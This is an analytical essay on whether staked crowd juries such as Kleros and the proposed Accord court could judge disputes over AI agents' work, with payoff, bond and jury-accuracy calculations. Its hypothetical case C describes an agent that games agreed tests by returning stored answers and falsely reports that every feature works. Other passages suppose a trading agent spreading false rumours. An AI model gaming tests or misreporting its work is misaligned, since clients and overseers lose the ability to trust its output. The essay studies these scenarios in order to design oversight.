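# Staked crowd juries as judges of AI agent behaviour: incentives, attacks and track record

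## How a staked jury decides a dispute

A staked jury is a panel of strangers who have deposited money to be eligible to judge other people's disputes. A computer program picks the panel at random from everyone who has made a deposit, and larger deposits improve the odds of being picked. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and each then gains or loses money depending on whether their vote matches the final ruling. Kleros, the best-known court of this kind, has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2019. In 2026 several groups proposed similar bodies for disputes about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone else, such as spending money or running code. Whether such a jury could oversee agents depends largely on what the procedure gives jurors an incentive to do.

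### Why a contract made of code needs a judge

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. A token is a unit that people can own and trade, with a smart contract keeping count. One example is USDC, which tracks the value of the US dollar. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller has delivered, and a smart contract can do this without a bank or marketplace.

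Schwartzbach (2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*) points out that when a buyer and seller disagree, no program can establish whether a book arrived or a roofer fixed the roof, because delivery happens off the blockchain. Buterin (2014, *SchellingCoin*) gives the example of the temperature in Berlin. Cryptography cannot determine whether it is 11 degrees or 17, so somebody has to read a thermometer, and somebody has to decide which thermometers to trust. An oracle is any system that brings such outside facts onto a blockchain. Quality is even harder to establish, because a client and a contractor can agree on every file that changed hands and still disagree about whether the website was good enough.

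The escrow contract needs an arbiter, but in theory the arbiter does not have to be very accurate. In Schwartzbach's model, each side of a dispute puts up a wager, and whoever loses the arbitration forfeits it. The wager has to be large enough that a cheat gives in and small enough that an honest party still fights, which means it must lie between xγ/(1−γ) and x(1−γ)/γ, where x is the price and γ is the arbiter's error rate. For a 2,000-dollar job and an arbiter who is wrong one time in five, any wager between 500 and 8,000 dollars works. The range narrows as the error rate rises, and at one half no wager works. Any arbiter more accurate than a coin toss can therefore make honesty the best policy for both sides, provided that they care only about money.

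### From focal points to a court

The idea of using a crowd of strangers as an arbiter goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. According to *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021), the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an answer that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. In Buterin's example, two prisoners in separate rooms go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight, and most people pick 100000.

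SchellingCoin was a proposal to collect facts the same way. Participants would submit a scrambled record of the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency, and reveal it one step later. The program would sort the answers and reward everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles, without anyone checking the price. The scheme relied on truth being the easiest answer for strangers to converge on, since a shared lie is hard to coordinate. Buterin granted that large-scale collusion might break it. *Augur*, a platform for betting on future events, put a related scheme to use. *Augur* (2015) describes a design in which holders of the platform's token stake it on what happened, earn fees for doing so, and can post larger and larger bonds against an outcome they think is wrong.

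Kleros extended the payment rule from questions of fact to questions of judgement. In the standard example from Lesaege and colleagues, a French entrepreneur rejects a website that a programmer in Guatemala has built for her, and the disputed sum, a couple of hundred dollars, is too small to pay for a lawyer. Three jurors who have signed up for a court on website quality receive the evidence by email. Lesaege and colleagues accept that a subjective question may have no single obvious focal point, but they argue that some options will still stand out more than others and that jurors need only make a net gain over many cases.

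### One dispute from filing to payment

*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a court on the Kleros model for another blockchain, Solana, and works through one dispute with numbers. The contractor in that example is a human developer, replaced here by an AI agent. A client has ordered web development from the agent and has 2,000 USDC in escrow. The agent's operator, the company that deploys it and answers for it, says the work is done, and the client disagrees. The procedure is the same as for a human developer, because the court's program handles a question, a list of options and some addresses, regardless of who or what the addresses belong to.

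The escrow contract files the dispute with a pool of web-development jurors and gives them two options: release the money to the operator or refund the client. Filing costs 20 USDC. Three jurors receive 5 USDC each, and the remaining 5 goes into a reserve that rewards a successful appeal and returns to the filer if nobody appeals. The court's terms are fixed at filing, so nobody can change the penalty during the case. The escrow contract determines who bears the fee. Lesaege and colleagues sketch a version in which both sides deposit the fee, the winner gets its deposit back, and a side that fails to deposit loses by default.

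The court then draws the jurors. Every juror in the pool has a stake of at least 1,000 units, which is a deposit the court can take from. Schuh doesn't specify which token the stake consists of, so one unit is worth one dollar in all the arithmetic from here on. The stakes can be pictured end to end along a line. An outside service supplies a random number with a proof that it is genuine, and the program turns that number into one position on the line for each seat. The juror whose stake covers the position gets the seat. In a pool of 100,000 dollars, a juror with 5,000 has about a 5 percent chance at each seat and a juror with 1,000 has about 1 percent.

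The evidence stays off the blockchain, which stores only its hash, a short string computed from the files by a standard formula that gives a different result if anyone alters them. In a case about an agent, the files would presumably be the client's instructions, the delivered code and the agent's logs. A custodian named by the pool passes them to the jurors in encrypted form, or the filer can publish them or send them to the jurors directly. Each juror recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. A match proves that the files are the ones the filer submitted, but they could still be forged or selective.

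Jurors then vote in two steps, a method called commit-reveal. First, each juror publishes one hash made from their vote, a secret random string and a personal key. (Without the random string, anyone could hash both possible votes and see which one matched.) Once all three jurors have committed, or the deadline for committing has passed, they publish their votes and strings, and the program checks these against the hashes. A juror therefore cannot look up the others' votes and copy them, though jurors can still tell each other how they voted.

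Each Kleros court can choose whether to hide votes while voting is under way. *Parameterization for Kleros courts*, by George, who directs research at Kleros, gives three reasons not to: hidden voting takes longer, each of its two steps costs a transaction fee, and jurors forget to come back for the second step. George thinks open votes are tolerable where an appeal is likely, because a juror who sees a wrong majority forming can still profit by voting against it.

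The option with the most votes wins, provided that at least two thirds of the panel open their votes. If fewer do, or if the vote ties, the program draws a new panel. After three failed attempts, the case ends with the fees returned and no ruling. If the vote does produce a result, a 72-hour appeal window opens, in which anyone can pay to have a larger panel hear the case again. For example, if two jurors vote for a refund and one for release, and nobody appeals, the escrow contract reads the ruling and returns the 2,000 USDC to the client.

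The jurors' accounts settle last. A vote is coherent if it matches the final ruling. The two coherent jurors split the 15 USDC in fees and get 7 each after rounding down. The third juror loses 200 dollars of stake, a penalty called slashing, and each coherent juror receives 100 of it, for a total gain of 107 dollars. The slash is a fifth of the minimum stake, so a juror with 50,000 dollars in the pool would also lose 200. If the panel had been unanimous, each juror would have made 5 dollars.

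Jurors gain or lose according to the final ruling, even if their own panel voted differently. If the operator had appealed and a larger panel had ruled for release, the two jurors who voted for a refund would each have lost 200, and the dissenter would have received that combined 400 plus all 15 in fees.

Without an appeal, the case costs the filer 15 USDC plus transaction fees, under one percent of the sum in dispute. It takes about four days, including a three-day appeal window. Kleros goes through much the same stages, but more slowly. Its *What happens during a dispute?* lists them as evidence, commit, vote, appeal and execution. For the Kleros Curation court, which handles fairly simple cases, George gives periods of 39 hours for evidence, 81 for voting and 54 for appeals, a little over seven days in total.

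### The juror's choice as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and a juror's vote is a clear example. The table shows one juror's gain or loss in dollars under the terms above, assuming nobody appeals and ignoring the juror's time and transaction fees.

| This juror | Other two both vote refund | Other two split | Other two both vote release |
|---|---|---|---|
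| votes refund | +5 | +107 | −200 |
| votes release | −200 | +107 | +5 |
| commits a vote but never opens it | −200 | −200 | −200 |

A dominant strategy does better than every alternative, whatever the other players do. A weakly dominant strategy never does worse than any alternative and does better in at least one case. A juror has neither, because voting for a refund is better in the left column and voting for release is better in the right.

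By contrast, a juror who has already committed a vote for refund must decide whether to open it. Opening it brings 5, 107 or −200, while keeping it shut always brings −200, so opening is weakly dominant. If the court charged 250 for silence, opening would be better in all three columns and therefore strictly dominant. Kleros allows this, because its penalty for silence must be at least as large as the one for an incoherent vote.

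A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Three votes for refund are an equilibrium, because a juror who switches loses 200 instead of gaining 5. Three votes for release are another, with the same payoffs. Both are equilibria whether the agent delivered a working website or an empty folder. The payoffs in the table don't depend on the quality of the work, so quality can affect the verdict only through how the jurors expect each other to vote. The design relies on the truth being the focal point that settles those expectations.

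### Drawn juries and token votes

A token vote also uses stakes, sealed votes and penalties for disagreement, but it is open to all holders of a token and weights each vote by the voter's holdings. The main example is UMA, an optimistic oracle, which is a system that accepts a bonded claim about the world unless someone challenges it in time. UMA reports that 99.8 percent of requests end without a challenge. The rest go to a vote of everyone who has staked UMA tokens. Stakers have 24 hours to commit their votes and another 24 to reveal them. An outcome needs at least 65 percent of the staked tokens behind it, and the program slashes stakers who voted the other way or did not vote. The token holders in *Augur* are another example.

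Stake works differently in a token vote than in a jury. In a token vote, somebody with a quarter of the staked tokens has a quarter of the possible votes on every question. In a court like Accord, the same person's stake determines their chance of being drawn for a seat, and each seated juror has one vote. With a quarter of the pool under a single key, that person would miss a three-seat panel about four times in ten, and could not know in advance which cases those would be.

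A jury also requires far less attention than a token vote, because three people study the file instead of the whole membership. Those three can be drawn from a pool with the right skills. But they are a small sample, and after the draw, anyone who wants to pressure them knows which three addresses to approach. A jury therefore needs appeals to larger panels, whereas a token vote is already open to every member.

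Kleros and Accord differ on how far to separate votes from wealth. Kleros picks jurors by drawing staked tokens, so the same juror can be drawn more than once. In an example from Lesaege and colleagues, six people have staked 10,000 tokens between them and the program draws five of those tokens. Three owners get one vote each, and a fourth gets two, with twice as much to win or lose. Lesaege and colleagues defend this as safer than limiting each address to one vote, because a large holder could then spread tokens over many addresses and get more votes than an honest juror who kept the same number at one address.

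Accord does impose that limit by drawing again whenever the draw lands on a juror who already has a seat in the round. But the limit applies to keys, and Schuh concedes that one human can hold several. A juror with 5,000 dollars under one key can hold at most one of three seats, while the same juror with 1,000 dollars under each of five keys could, with luck, hold all three. The objection from the Kleros paper therefore applies to Accord in full, unless a pool also checks who is behind each key. Under Schuh's design, a pool can choose to admit only keys with a credential, for instance from a professional society or a service that certifies unique humans. Kleros had a similar plan in 2021 for a type of court with one vote per address, open only to people on a register of verified humans. In either court, enforcing one vote per person would depend on the checks that the credential issuer or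 the register actually makes.

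## What overseeing AI agents would require of a jury

A court like Kleros or Accord can rule for any escrow contract whose author builds it to accept the ruling. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from February 2026 for escrow contracts that AI agents would use, has a role that such a court could fill. (An ERC is a proposal for a common format that lets programs by different authors work together on Ethereum.) Under the draft, a client puts the price of a job into escrow, the agent submits a reference to its work, and a single address, the evaluator, decides whether the contract pays the agent's operator or refunds the client. The evaluator cannot split the money, and nobody can appeal: "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final."

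### A jury as the evaluator

The evaluator can be the client, a third party or another smart contract. Contributors to the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, on a forum for Ethereum developers, described two ways to abuse this. An operator who secretly controls the evaluator's address can approve an empty delivery and collect the payment, and the public record will look the same as for an honest job. A client who acts as evaluator can reject good work and take the refund. Some contributors wanted to draw the evaluator at random from people who have staked tokens, and one group had this running on a test network, with a minimum stake of one token and a 24-hour wait before a new staker became eligible. Their system draws one evaluator per job, whereas a jury contract would draw a panel.

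For the 2,000 USDC website job, the client could name the jury contract as evaluator when creating the job. Having jurors review every delivery would be expensive, so the contract would presumably approve any job the client does not object to within a few days and convene jurors only for the others. It would wait for the ruling and any appeals before instructing the escrow to pay or refund, because it cannot reverse that instruction.

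Some details of the draft would work against the operator. Every job has an expiry date, after which anyone can trigger a refund. A case on Schuh's terms takes about four days without an appeal, so a client who objects late could get the money back because the job expired before the jury ruled. The same would happen if too few jurors voted, since Schuh's court stops after three failed attempts. The client can also attach a hook, a program that runs before and after most steps of the job and can block them. A malicious or faulty hook could block the jury's approval until the job expires, and the refund is the only step that no hook can block. An operator would have to check both the expiry date and the hook before accepting the job.

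The jury's pay is a problem too. In the draft's sample code, the evaluator can earn a fee for approving a job but gets nothing for rejecting one. Jurors paid from that fee would have a reason to approve bad work, so their pay would have to come from another source, such as the filing fee in Schuh's example.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the draft's escrow code unchanged on a local copy of Ethereum for *SoK*, their survey of payment systems for agents. The jobs asked for the hash of a document, so anyone could check the answers. When one party controlled the evaluator, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong answers and only 8 of 16 right ones. A program that checked the hash stopped payments for wrong answers, but half of the right answers still went unpaid because whoever ran the evaluator could decline to start the check. When the agent's side could also start it, the escrow paid for all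 16. The researchers scripted these situations, so the counts are not failure rates, but they suggest that even with an accurate jury, the agent's side must be able to bring a case before the deadline.

A second draft standard is less suitable for a jury. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries for agents, which would hold identities, client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, mentions "trusted judges" as possible checkers. Only the agent's owner or operator can request a check, so a jury could certify work at their request but could not hear a client's complaint. The text also leaves penalties to other protocols.

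### The case for a court without a state

Proponents argue that agents need such bodies because ordinary courts are out of reach. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that an agent cannot be sued because it has no legal identity, and that neither shame nor prison deters it. Agents identify themselves by cryptographic keys, which anyone can create without proving who they are. They may also trade in tiny sums, such as a tenth of a cent for one query to an AI model, while a card processor charges at least 30 cents per payment. Xu proposes a smart contract that serves as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. *RFC*, a forum post from September 2026, compares agents to foreigners in ancient Rome, who needed their own legal procedure. Its "procedure manifests" would have AI models do the judging. Internet Court would also use AI judges and, according to The Sociable, connects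 ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 to several dispute services, including Kleros and UMA.

The older argument for Kleros, that a small cross-border dispute is not worth hiring a lawyer for, also applies here. And if the client knows the operator only by a blockchain key, the client doesn't know whom to sue.

Established arbitrators draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same facts. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* (2026) argues for a framework that ties agents' actions to real-world accountability. Forkast's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* reports the association's view that contract and agency law fit AI agents badly, and that courts will impose rules if the industry does not set its own. The association sells arbitration, so it has an interest in this conclusion, as blockchain developers have in theirs.

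A client can sue an AI agent's operator if the operator can be identified and has some assets, so it matters less that nobody can sue the agent itself. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a proposed dispute protocol for agents, relies on this by always treating the people or companies behind the agents as the parties. An agent can flag a problem but cannot file a case. The arbitrators come from a list that a company vets, and pools of staked jurors have to wait for a legal review.

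So the case for a staked jury is strongest where the operator is anonymous or far away and the sum is too small for a lawyer but large enough to pay jurors. The website job meets those conditions. Xu's smallest payments do not, because a case in Schuh's example costs the filer 15 USDC even without an appeal, which is 15,000 times a payment of a tenth of a cent. In Xu's own example of a contract acting as judge, the job is a computation with a cryptographic proof of completion, which a program can check without jurors.

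### What an agent's log can prove

An agent can leave a more complete record than most human contractors. Software can log each action with a time and a signature, and include a hash of the previous entry in each new one so that any later change is visible. Stone's protocol uses such logs, but it does not treat a valid log as proof that the client got what they asked for. For example, a log can show that an agent uploaded forty files at 14:05 and ran a set of tests, but not that the resulting checkout page is easy to use.

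Stone divides disputes along this line. A program decides whether a signature is valid, whether the agent's authority had expired, and whether an action broke a machine-readable limit that both sides had set. Arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough, what an ambiguous instruction meant, and whether work that meets every written requirement is still useless. Stone writes that about 40 percent of Kleros cases depend on ambiguous specifications, but gives no source for the figure, so it deserves little weight.

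Sun and colleagues give a proof of the same limit. Suppose two jobs leave identical records on the blockchain, with the same reference to the delivery and the same approval, but only one job's work meets the specification. If the rules allow both, nobody can tell from the record alone whether the approval was wrong. ERC-8183 allows both because the reference to the delivery need not be a hash of the files. A hash would establish which files the agent delivered. A test that both sides accepted beforehand would then settle whether those files meet the specification, but only on the points it covers.

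Existing records contain much less than this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found that what agents do for clients is largely unobservable, because the work happens off the blockchain. It also found no working registry for independent checks. *AgentValve* (2026) cites its finding that more than 98 percent of feedback records contain neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Jurors in a dispute would therefore have to rely on whatever the parties sent them.

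The operator usually holds the logs and has the most to lose from them. The parties would therefore need to agree before the job on what the agent records, who keeps a copy, and what jurors should conclude if part of the record is missing. They would also have to accept that strangers may read their source code or trading strategy.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a hypothetical dispute with unusually good evidence. A compliance agent has held up a payment of 340,000 euros to a commodity trader, and three human reviewers have 72 hours to rule. They can read a record of the agent's reasoning certified by secure hardware, and the scenario attributes their success to this record. But certification shows only that the text came from the agent unaltered. The text could still leave out what actually produced the decision. The reviewers are also specialists, one of them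 from the company's own compliance team, with knowledge that a staked jury would not normally have.

### Three disputes a jury might face

The following cases differ mainly in how much of the question can be settled with a log or a test. The reading times are rough guesses for illustration. A juror's time is assumed to be worth one dollar a minute, so the 5-dollar fee in Schuh's example pays for five minutes.

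In case A, an agent delivers the code for the 2,000 USDC website on time, and the client says that it misses the specification. The jurors must decide whether the code meets the specification. They need the specification, the exact files, the results of any agreed tests and preferably a working copy of the site. A juror who knows web development might need an hour, which would cost 60 dollars. Some of the requirements have an agreed standard. If the specification requires the page to load within two seconds on a stated connection, three strangers can measure that and get nearly the same result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls software something of an exception among the fields in which agents work, because programs can check the output and errors come to light quickly. But if the client also asked for a "modern" design, no test can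 settle whether the site has one.

In case B, a client gives a trading agent 40,000 dollars and a mandate to take "moderate risk", with no more than a fifth of the money in any one token. The agent loses 12,000 dollars over a weekend, and its operator says the mandate allowed every trade. The jurors have to decide whether it did, which is different from deciding whether the trades were wise. If the agent traded on a blockchain, nobody disputes what it bought and sold. Stone's protocol would leave the one-fifth limit to code, which can check it trade by trade. To judge "moderate risk", the jurors need the prices and news available at the time of each trade, and they have to ignore the loss. Someone who knows the market might need four hours, which would cost 240 dollars. Traders' professional norms about risk leave room for disagreement, and a juror from outside the field may not know them.

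In case C, a client discovers that an agent's software passes the agreed tests only because the code recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. The agent had reported that every feature worked. The client accuses it of gaming the tests and of deception, and these accusations need different evidence. Jurors can establish the gaming from the code and a few new tests. To rule on deception, they would have to know what information the agent had when it wrote its report. They would need to read its instructions, the test results it had received and its intermediate reasoning, and probably run the same model again under changed conditions to see whether the behaviour recurs. An operator who rents the model from a developer may be unable to rerun it, because the developer can alter or retire it.

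A juror could easily spend two working days on case C. At a dollar a minute that is 960 dollars, or 2,880 for a panel of three, which is more than the price of the website. Jurors would also have no agreed standard to apply. They could reasonably disagree about whether a false summary is deceptive if the full log, which the client also received, contained the truth, or if the operator had instructed the agent to sound confident. Deception is not among the nine kinds of claim listed in Stone's protocol. People who want to oversee AI systems would probably care more about case C than about a slow web page, but strangers have the least basis for judging it.

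### How large a bond has to be

A jury can influence operators only if losing a case costs them something. Suppose an operator deposits a bond B and forfeits all of it if the jury rules against its agent. The operator can gain an amount G from misconduct, such as having the agent skip most of the work.

Let d be the chance that a guilty operator faces a dispute, and r the chance that the jury then rules against it. Misconduct brings in G and costs B × d × r on average. An honest operator can also lose. Let h be the chance that it faces a dispute and w the chance that the jury then wrongly rules against it, so that honesty costs B × h × w on average. Misconduct is worse for the operator than honesty when G − Bdr is less than −Bhw, which gives

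G < B(dr − hw).

Wrong rulings against honest operators weaken deterrence, because an operator gains less by behaving well if it may lose the bond anyway. If hw is as large as dr, a bond of any size will fail to deter misbehaviour.

The table assumes that the gain is 500 dollars and that one honest operator in ten faces a dispute. The better jury rules against 80 percent of guilty operators and 20 percent of honest ones. The coin-flip jury rules against half of each.

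| Jury | Chance that a guilty operator faces a dispute | dr − hw | Bond must exceed | Honest operator's average loss per job at that bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better jury | 0.5 | 0.38 | $1,316 | $26 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.20 | $2,500 | $125 |
| Better jury | 0.1 | 0.06 | $8,333 | $167 |
| Coin flip | 0.1 | 0 | no bond is enough | none applies |

The coin flip in the second row can deter misconduct because clients dispute bad work five times as often as good work, so a complaint is evidence of bad work even though the ruling is not. Honest operators pay for the jury's errors. They lose a 1,316-dollar bond on one job in fifty with the better jury, and a 2,500-dollar bond on one job in twenty with the coin flip. The coin flip's errors average 125 dollars a job, so an honest operator whose profit is less than that would leave the market. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about evaluators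 who post bonds, since a penalty large enough to deter the dishonest must still leave honest people willing to take part.

The second row would probably not describe a coin-flip jury for long. Once clients noticed that rulings were random, any of them could spend 15 USDC on a case for an even chance of getting 2,000 back. Disputes against honest operators would become as common as disputes against guilty ones, and deterrence would disappear. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on r and w, which in turn depend on whether jurors study the evidence.

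In case A, the price held in escrow serves as part of the bond, because an operator that loses the ruling also loses the 2,000 USDC. If skipping the work saves the operator 500 dollars, the better jury deters it without a separate bond, and the coin-flip jury requires a bond of only 500 dollars. Deterrence is harder in case B, because an operator whose agent sold the client overpriced tokens from the operator's own holdings could gain the entire 12,000 dollars. Even with the better jury, the bond would have to exceed 31,579 dollars, almost four fifths of the money under management.

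In case C, the operator may not have chosen the misconduct, because a model can game a test without being told to. Forfeiting the bond does not affect the model, but the bond can still give the operator a reason to test and supervise its agent. G is then the money the operator saves by not doing so. But where jurors cannot tell a deceptive agent from an honest one, r is close to w, and the jury adds little to the fact that the client complained.

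### What a ruling after the fact cannot reach

The formula assumes that the operator can afford the bond. If it can post only 800 dollars, the bond deters only misconduct worth up to 304 dollars under the better jury. Each job also needs its own bond, because an operator with a single bond of 1,316 dollars could cheat on twenty jobs at once, gain 10,000 dollars and lose at most the bond. But large bonds keep out small operators, whom an open market is supposed to admit.

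An operator with a ruined reputation can return under a new key, which avoids almost every penalty except the loss of a bond it has already paid. Xiong and colleagues found that a single Ethereum transaction registered as many as 182 agent identities, and because each identity is a token, its owner can sell it. Good reputations are also cheap to fake. Posting a feedback record cost about five and a half cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. On Ethereum, the researchers flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. The most-rated agent in their data had 1,552 records with an average score of 99.9, and they calculated that one extreme entry could bring that average down to zero. Under these conditions, a jury can't rely on an operator's fear of losing its reputation.

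A jury also depends on somebody noticing the harm and filing a case. An agent that overcharges ten million clients by a tenth of a cent each takes 10,000 dollars, and no single client has a reason to object. Subtle misconduct may go unnoticed even when the sums are large. The third row of the table shows that the necessary bond rises from 1,316 to 8,333 dollars when clients dispute one bad job in ten instead of one in two. Deception is likely to have a low d, because a fooled client does not know there is anything to dispute.

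The people who notice an agent's misbehaviour may have no right to file a claim. ERC-8183 has roles for the client, the provider of the work and the evaluator, and nobody else can ask for a refund before the job expires. If a trading agent makes money for its client by spreading false rumours about a token, the token's other holders lose, while the client and the operator are both content. A bond contract could let anybody file a claim, but this would also make it easier to harass honest operators, which raises h along with d.

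A ruling cannot make leaked data private again, and a bond pays out no more than its own amount. A ruling may not recover a client's money either. ERC-8183 includes an example in which a client gives an agent tokens to exchange for other tokens. The client's capital goes to the agent's side before the work begins, and only the service fee stays in escrow. If the evaluator rejects the job, the client gets the fee back and the agent's side gets back any tokens it had deposited, but none of the recovery steps in the example returns the client's capital. In a dispute like case B, a client could win the ruling and recover only the fee.

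Agents also act much faster than juries rule. Stone's protocol gives human arbitrators 24 hours to decide, followed by 48 hours for an appeal, which is quick by Kleros's standards. The trading agent in case B lost its client's money in a weekend, and it could go on trading while jurors read about the first loss. Reid and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that one of the distinctive risks of agents is that humans have fewer chances to intervene. Freezing the payment in escrow does not stop the agent, so someone would need the power to suspend its access to accounts and tools as soon as a dispute begins, and would have to decide whether to use that power before any juror had voted.

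## Paying jurors to agree with each other

A bond deters misconduct only if jurors rule against guilty operators more often than against honest ones. The designers of staked juries argue that paying jurors to agree with each other will achieve this.

### From agreement to truth

The argument goes as follows:

1. Jurors want to make money and have no other interest in the case.
2. The court pays each juror who matches the final ruling and slashes the rest.
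3. Each juror expects the others to recognise the right answer and vote for it.
4. Each juror therefore makes the most money by voting for the right answer.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes the simplest version, in which a voter earns a sum P for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. If voters expect each other to vote truthfully, each earns the most by doing the same, which gives everyone a reason to expect truthful votes. This reasoning is circular, as it is for any convention, such as driving on the right because other people do.

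Appeals make it harder for jurors to agree on some other answer in private. The final ruling may come from a panel that the court has not drawn yet, and nobody can make a deal with jurors who don't know they will serve. Schuh therefore expects each juror to vote for the verdict of the last panel the case is likely to reach.

The weakest premise is that jurors expect each other to see the right answer. A false answer can also be a focal point if it stands out. According to Schwartzbach, it was still a conjecture in 2020 that the truth is what stands out to Kleros jurors, because nobody had studied the court's error rate.

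The conclusion also needs a correction. Let p be a juror's estimate of the chance that an option will become the final ruling. A vote for that option brings, on average,

p × reward − (1 − p) × slash.

This rises with p, so a juror does best to vote for the expected winner. Lesaege and colleagues prove a similar result for a planned system in which jurors rank several options. A juror who thinks her vote will not affect the outcome does best to rank the options by their chance of winning. Voting for the true answer is best only if the juror believes true answers tend to win.

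### What a dissenting vote costs

Suppose a juror on Schuh's three-seat panel is sure the other two will vote the same way, but doesn't know which way. She earns 5 dollars if she votes with them and loses 200 dollars if she votes against them. If p is her probability of matching their vote, she breaks even when 5p = 200(1 − p), which gives p = 200/205, or about 97.6 percent. At 90 percent confidence, she expects to lose 15.50 dollars on the case.

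This threshold depends on counting one unit of stake as one dollar, which makes the slash forty times the fee. Schuh says a slash of two to ten times the fee is common. At those ratios, the juror would break even at 67 to 91 percent confidence.

The calculation changes if the other two jurors might disagree with each other, because the majority then collects the loser's stake. Apart from rounding, the three jurors' combined gain is always 15 dollars. If all three tossed coins, each would gain just under 5 dollars on average, with a one in four chance of losing 200 and an even chance of gaining 107. Ambiguous cases therefore don't reduce jurors' average income, but they make each juror's income erratic and move money from jurors who predict their colleagues' votes badly to those who predict them well.

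A juror who has been drawn loses 200 for not voting, so jurors who want to avoid ambiguous cases need to do so when choosing a pool. A pool with clear cases pays a steady 5 dollars a case. A pool with ambiguous cases suits people who are good at guessing what the majority will think, and people with enough money to absorb a week of losses. It doesn't suit a specialist with sound but unusual opinions, though the court probably needs her most in ambiguous cases. The Kleros defence that honest jurors come out ahead over many cases doesn't help her much, because she loses for the same reason each time.

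Appeals offer her some protection, which Lesaege and colleagues call the "lone voice of reason" effect. A lone dissenter collects 415 dollars if an appeal overturns the other two jurors' ruling and loses 200 dollars otherwise. If she had joined them, she would have made 5 dollars either way, because Schuh's court returns the stakes and fees when nobody on a panel was coherent. If r is the chance of a reversal, dissent pays better when 415r − 200(1 − r) is more than 5, which requires r to be above one third. That may be realistic in a dispute over a large sum, but many losers of small disputes will not bother to appeal.

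### When larger panels help

Schuh also has a statistical argument for trusting the verdict, which goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. Suppose that each of N jurors is right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is then

Σ C(N, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of N. For three jurors who are right 70 percent of the time, this gives 0.343 for a unanimous correct vote plus 0.441 for a correct vote of two to one, or 0.784 in total. The table applies the formula to the panel sizes in Schuh's court, where each appeal brings in a larger panel.

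| Accuracy of each juror | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors | 31 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| 55% | 57% | 61% | 65% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 21% | 13% |

If jurors are right less than half the time, each appeal makes a wrong verdict more likely. Jurors who are good judges in general can still be this unreliable on a particular kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. An agent's fluent but false progress report, as in case C, could mislead jurors similarly. Jurors' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since they all read the same file, and this problem would be worse if the jurors were AI models.

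Condorcet's formula assumes that jurors vote according to their own reading of the evidence, and paying them to agree can stop this. Suppose everyone in a pool knows that three quarters of complaints are justified, and that each juror reads a file correctly 70 percent of the time. A juror whose reading favours the operator should still put the chance that the complaint is justified at 56 percent, because most complaints are. If the other two jurors vote according to their own readings, she loses about 6 dollars on average by voting for the client and about 17 by voting for the operator, so she votes for the client, against her own reading.

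Once all jurors reason this way, each votes for the client in every case and makes 5 dollars each time. The court is right 75 percent of the time, whether it has three jurors or thirty-one, and it rules against every honest operator who faces a complaint. If the jurors voted on their own readings instead, the court would be right 78 percent of the time with three jurors and 99 percent with thirty-one.

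### Focal points in the three disputes

*Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller, 2026) argues that most disputes have no focal point, because the parties would settle to save the fees if the right answer were obvious. This seems too strong for disputes about agents. An operator who has delivered an empty folder and can come back under a new key may refuse to settle, hoping for a lucky ruling. Some easy cases will therefore reach a jury, but others will settle, so a court can expect a disproportionate share of hard ones.

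In case A, the part of the dispute about loading time has a good focal point, because every juror can expect the others to measure it. Kleros courts also have written policies, much like a judge's instructions to a jury, which can settle in advance what counts as a failure. The question of whether the design is "modern" may not have an answer that is correct independently of the vote, as Condorcet's formula requires, so jurors would be paid for guessing each other's taste.

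The form of the question can also change the focal point. Schuh's court allows a pool to ask for a number instead of a choice. The median then becomes the ruling, and only votes within one percent of it are coherent. Suppose jurors must estimate how much of the website the agent finished, and a careful juror settles on 63 percent. She is paid only if the median is within about 0.6 points of her figure. Other careful jurors are unlikely to come that close, so 50 may be a safer vote. Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller mention that splitting the difference attracts people because it is symmetrical, whatever its merits.

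A list of options can cause a similar problem. Lesaege and colleagues warn that several near-identical honest options may split the honest vote and make a single dishonest one stand out. If the jurors in case A could choose between a full refund and extensions of seven, eight or nine days, those who favoured more time would not know which extension to pick. They might settle on the refund because no other option resembles it.

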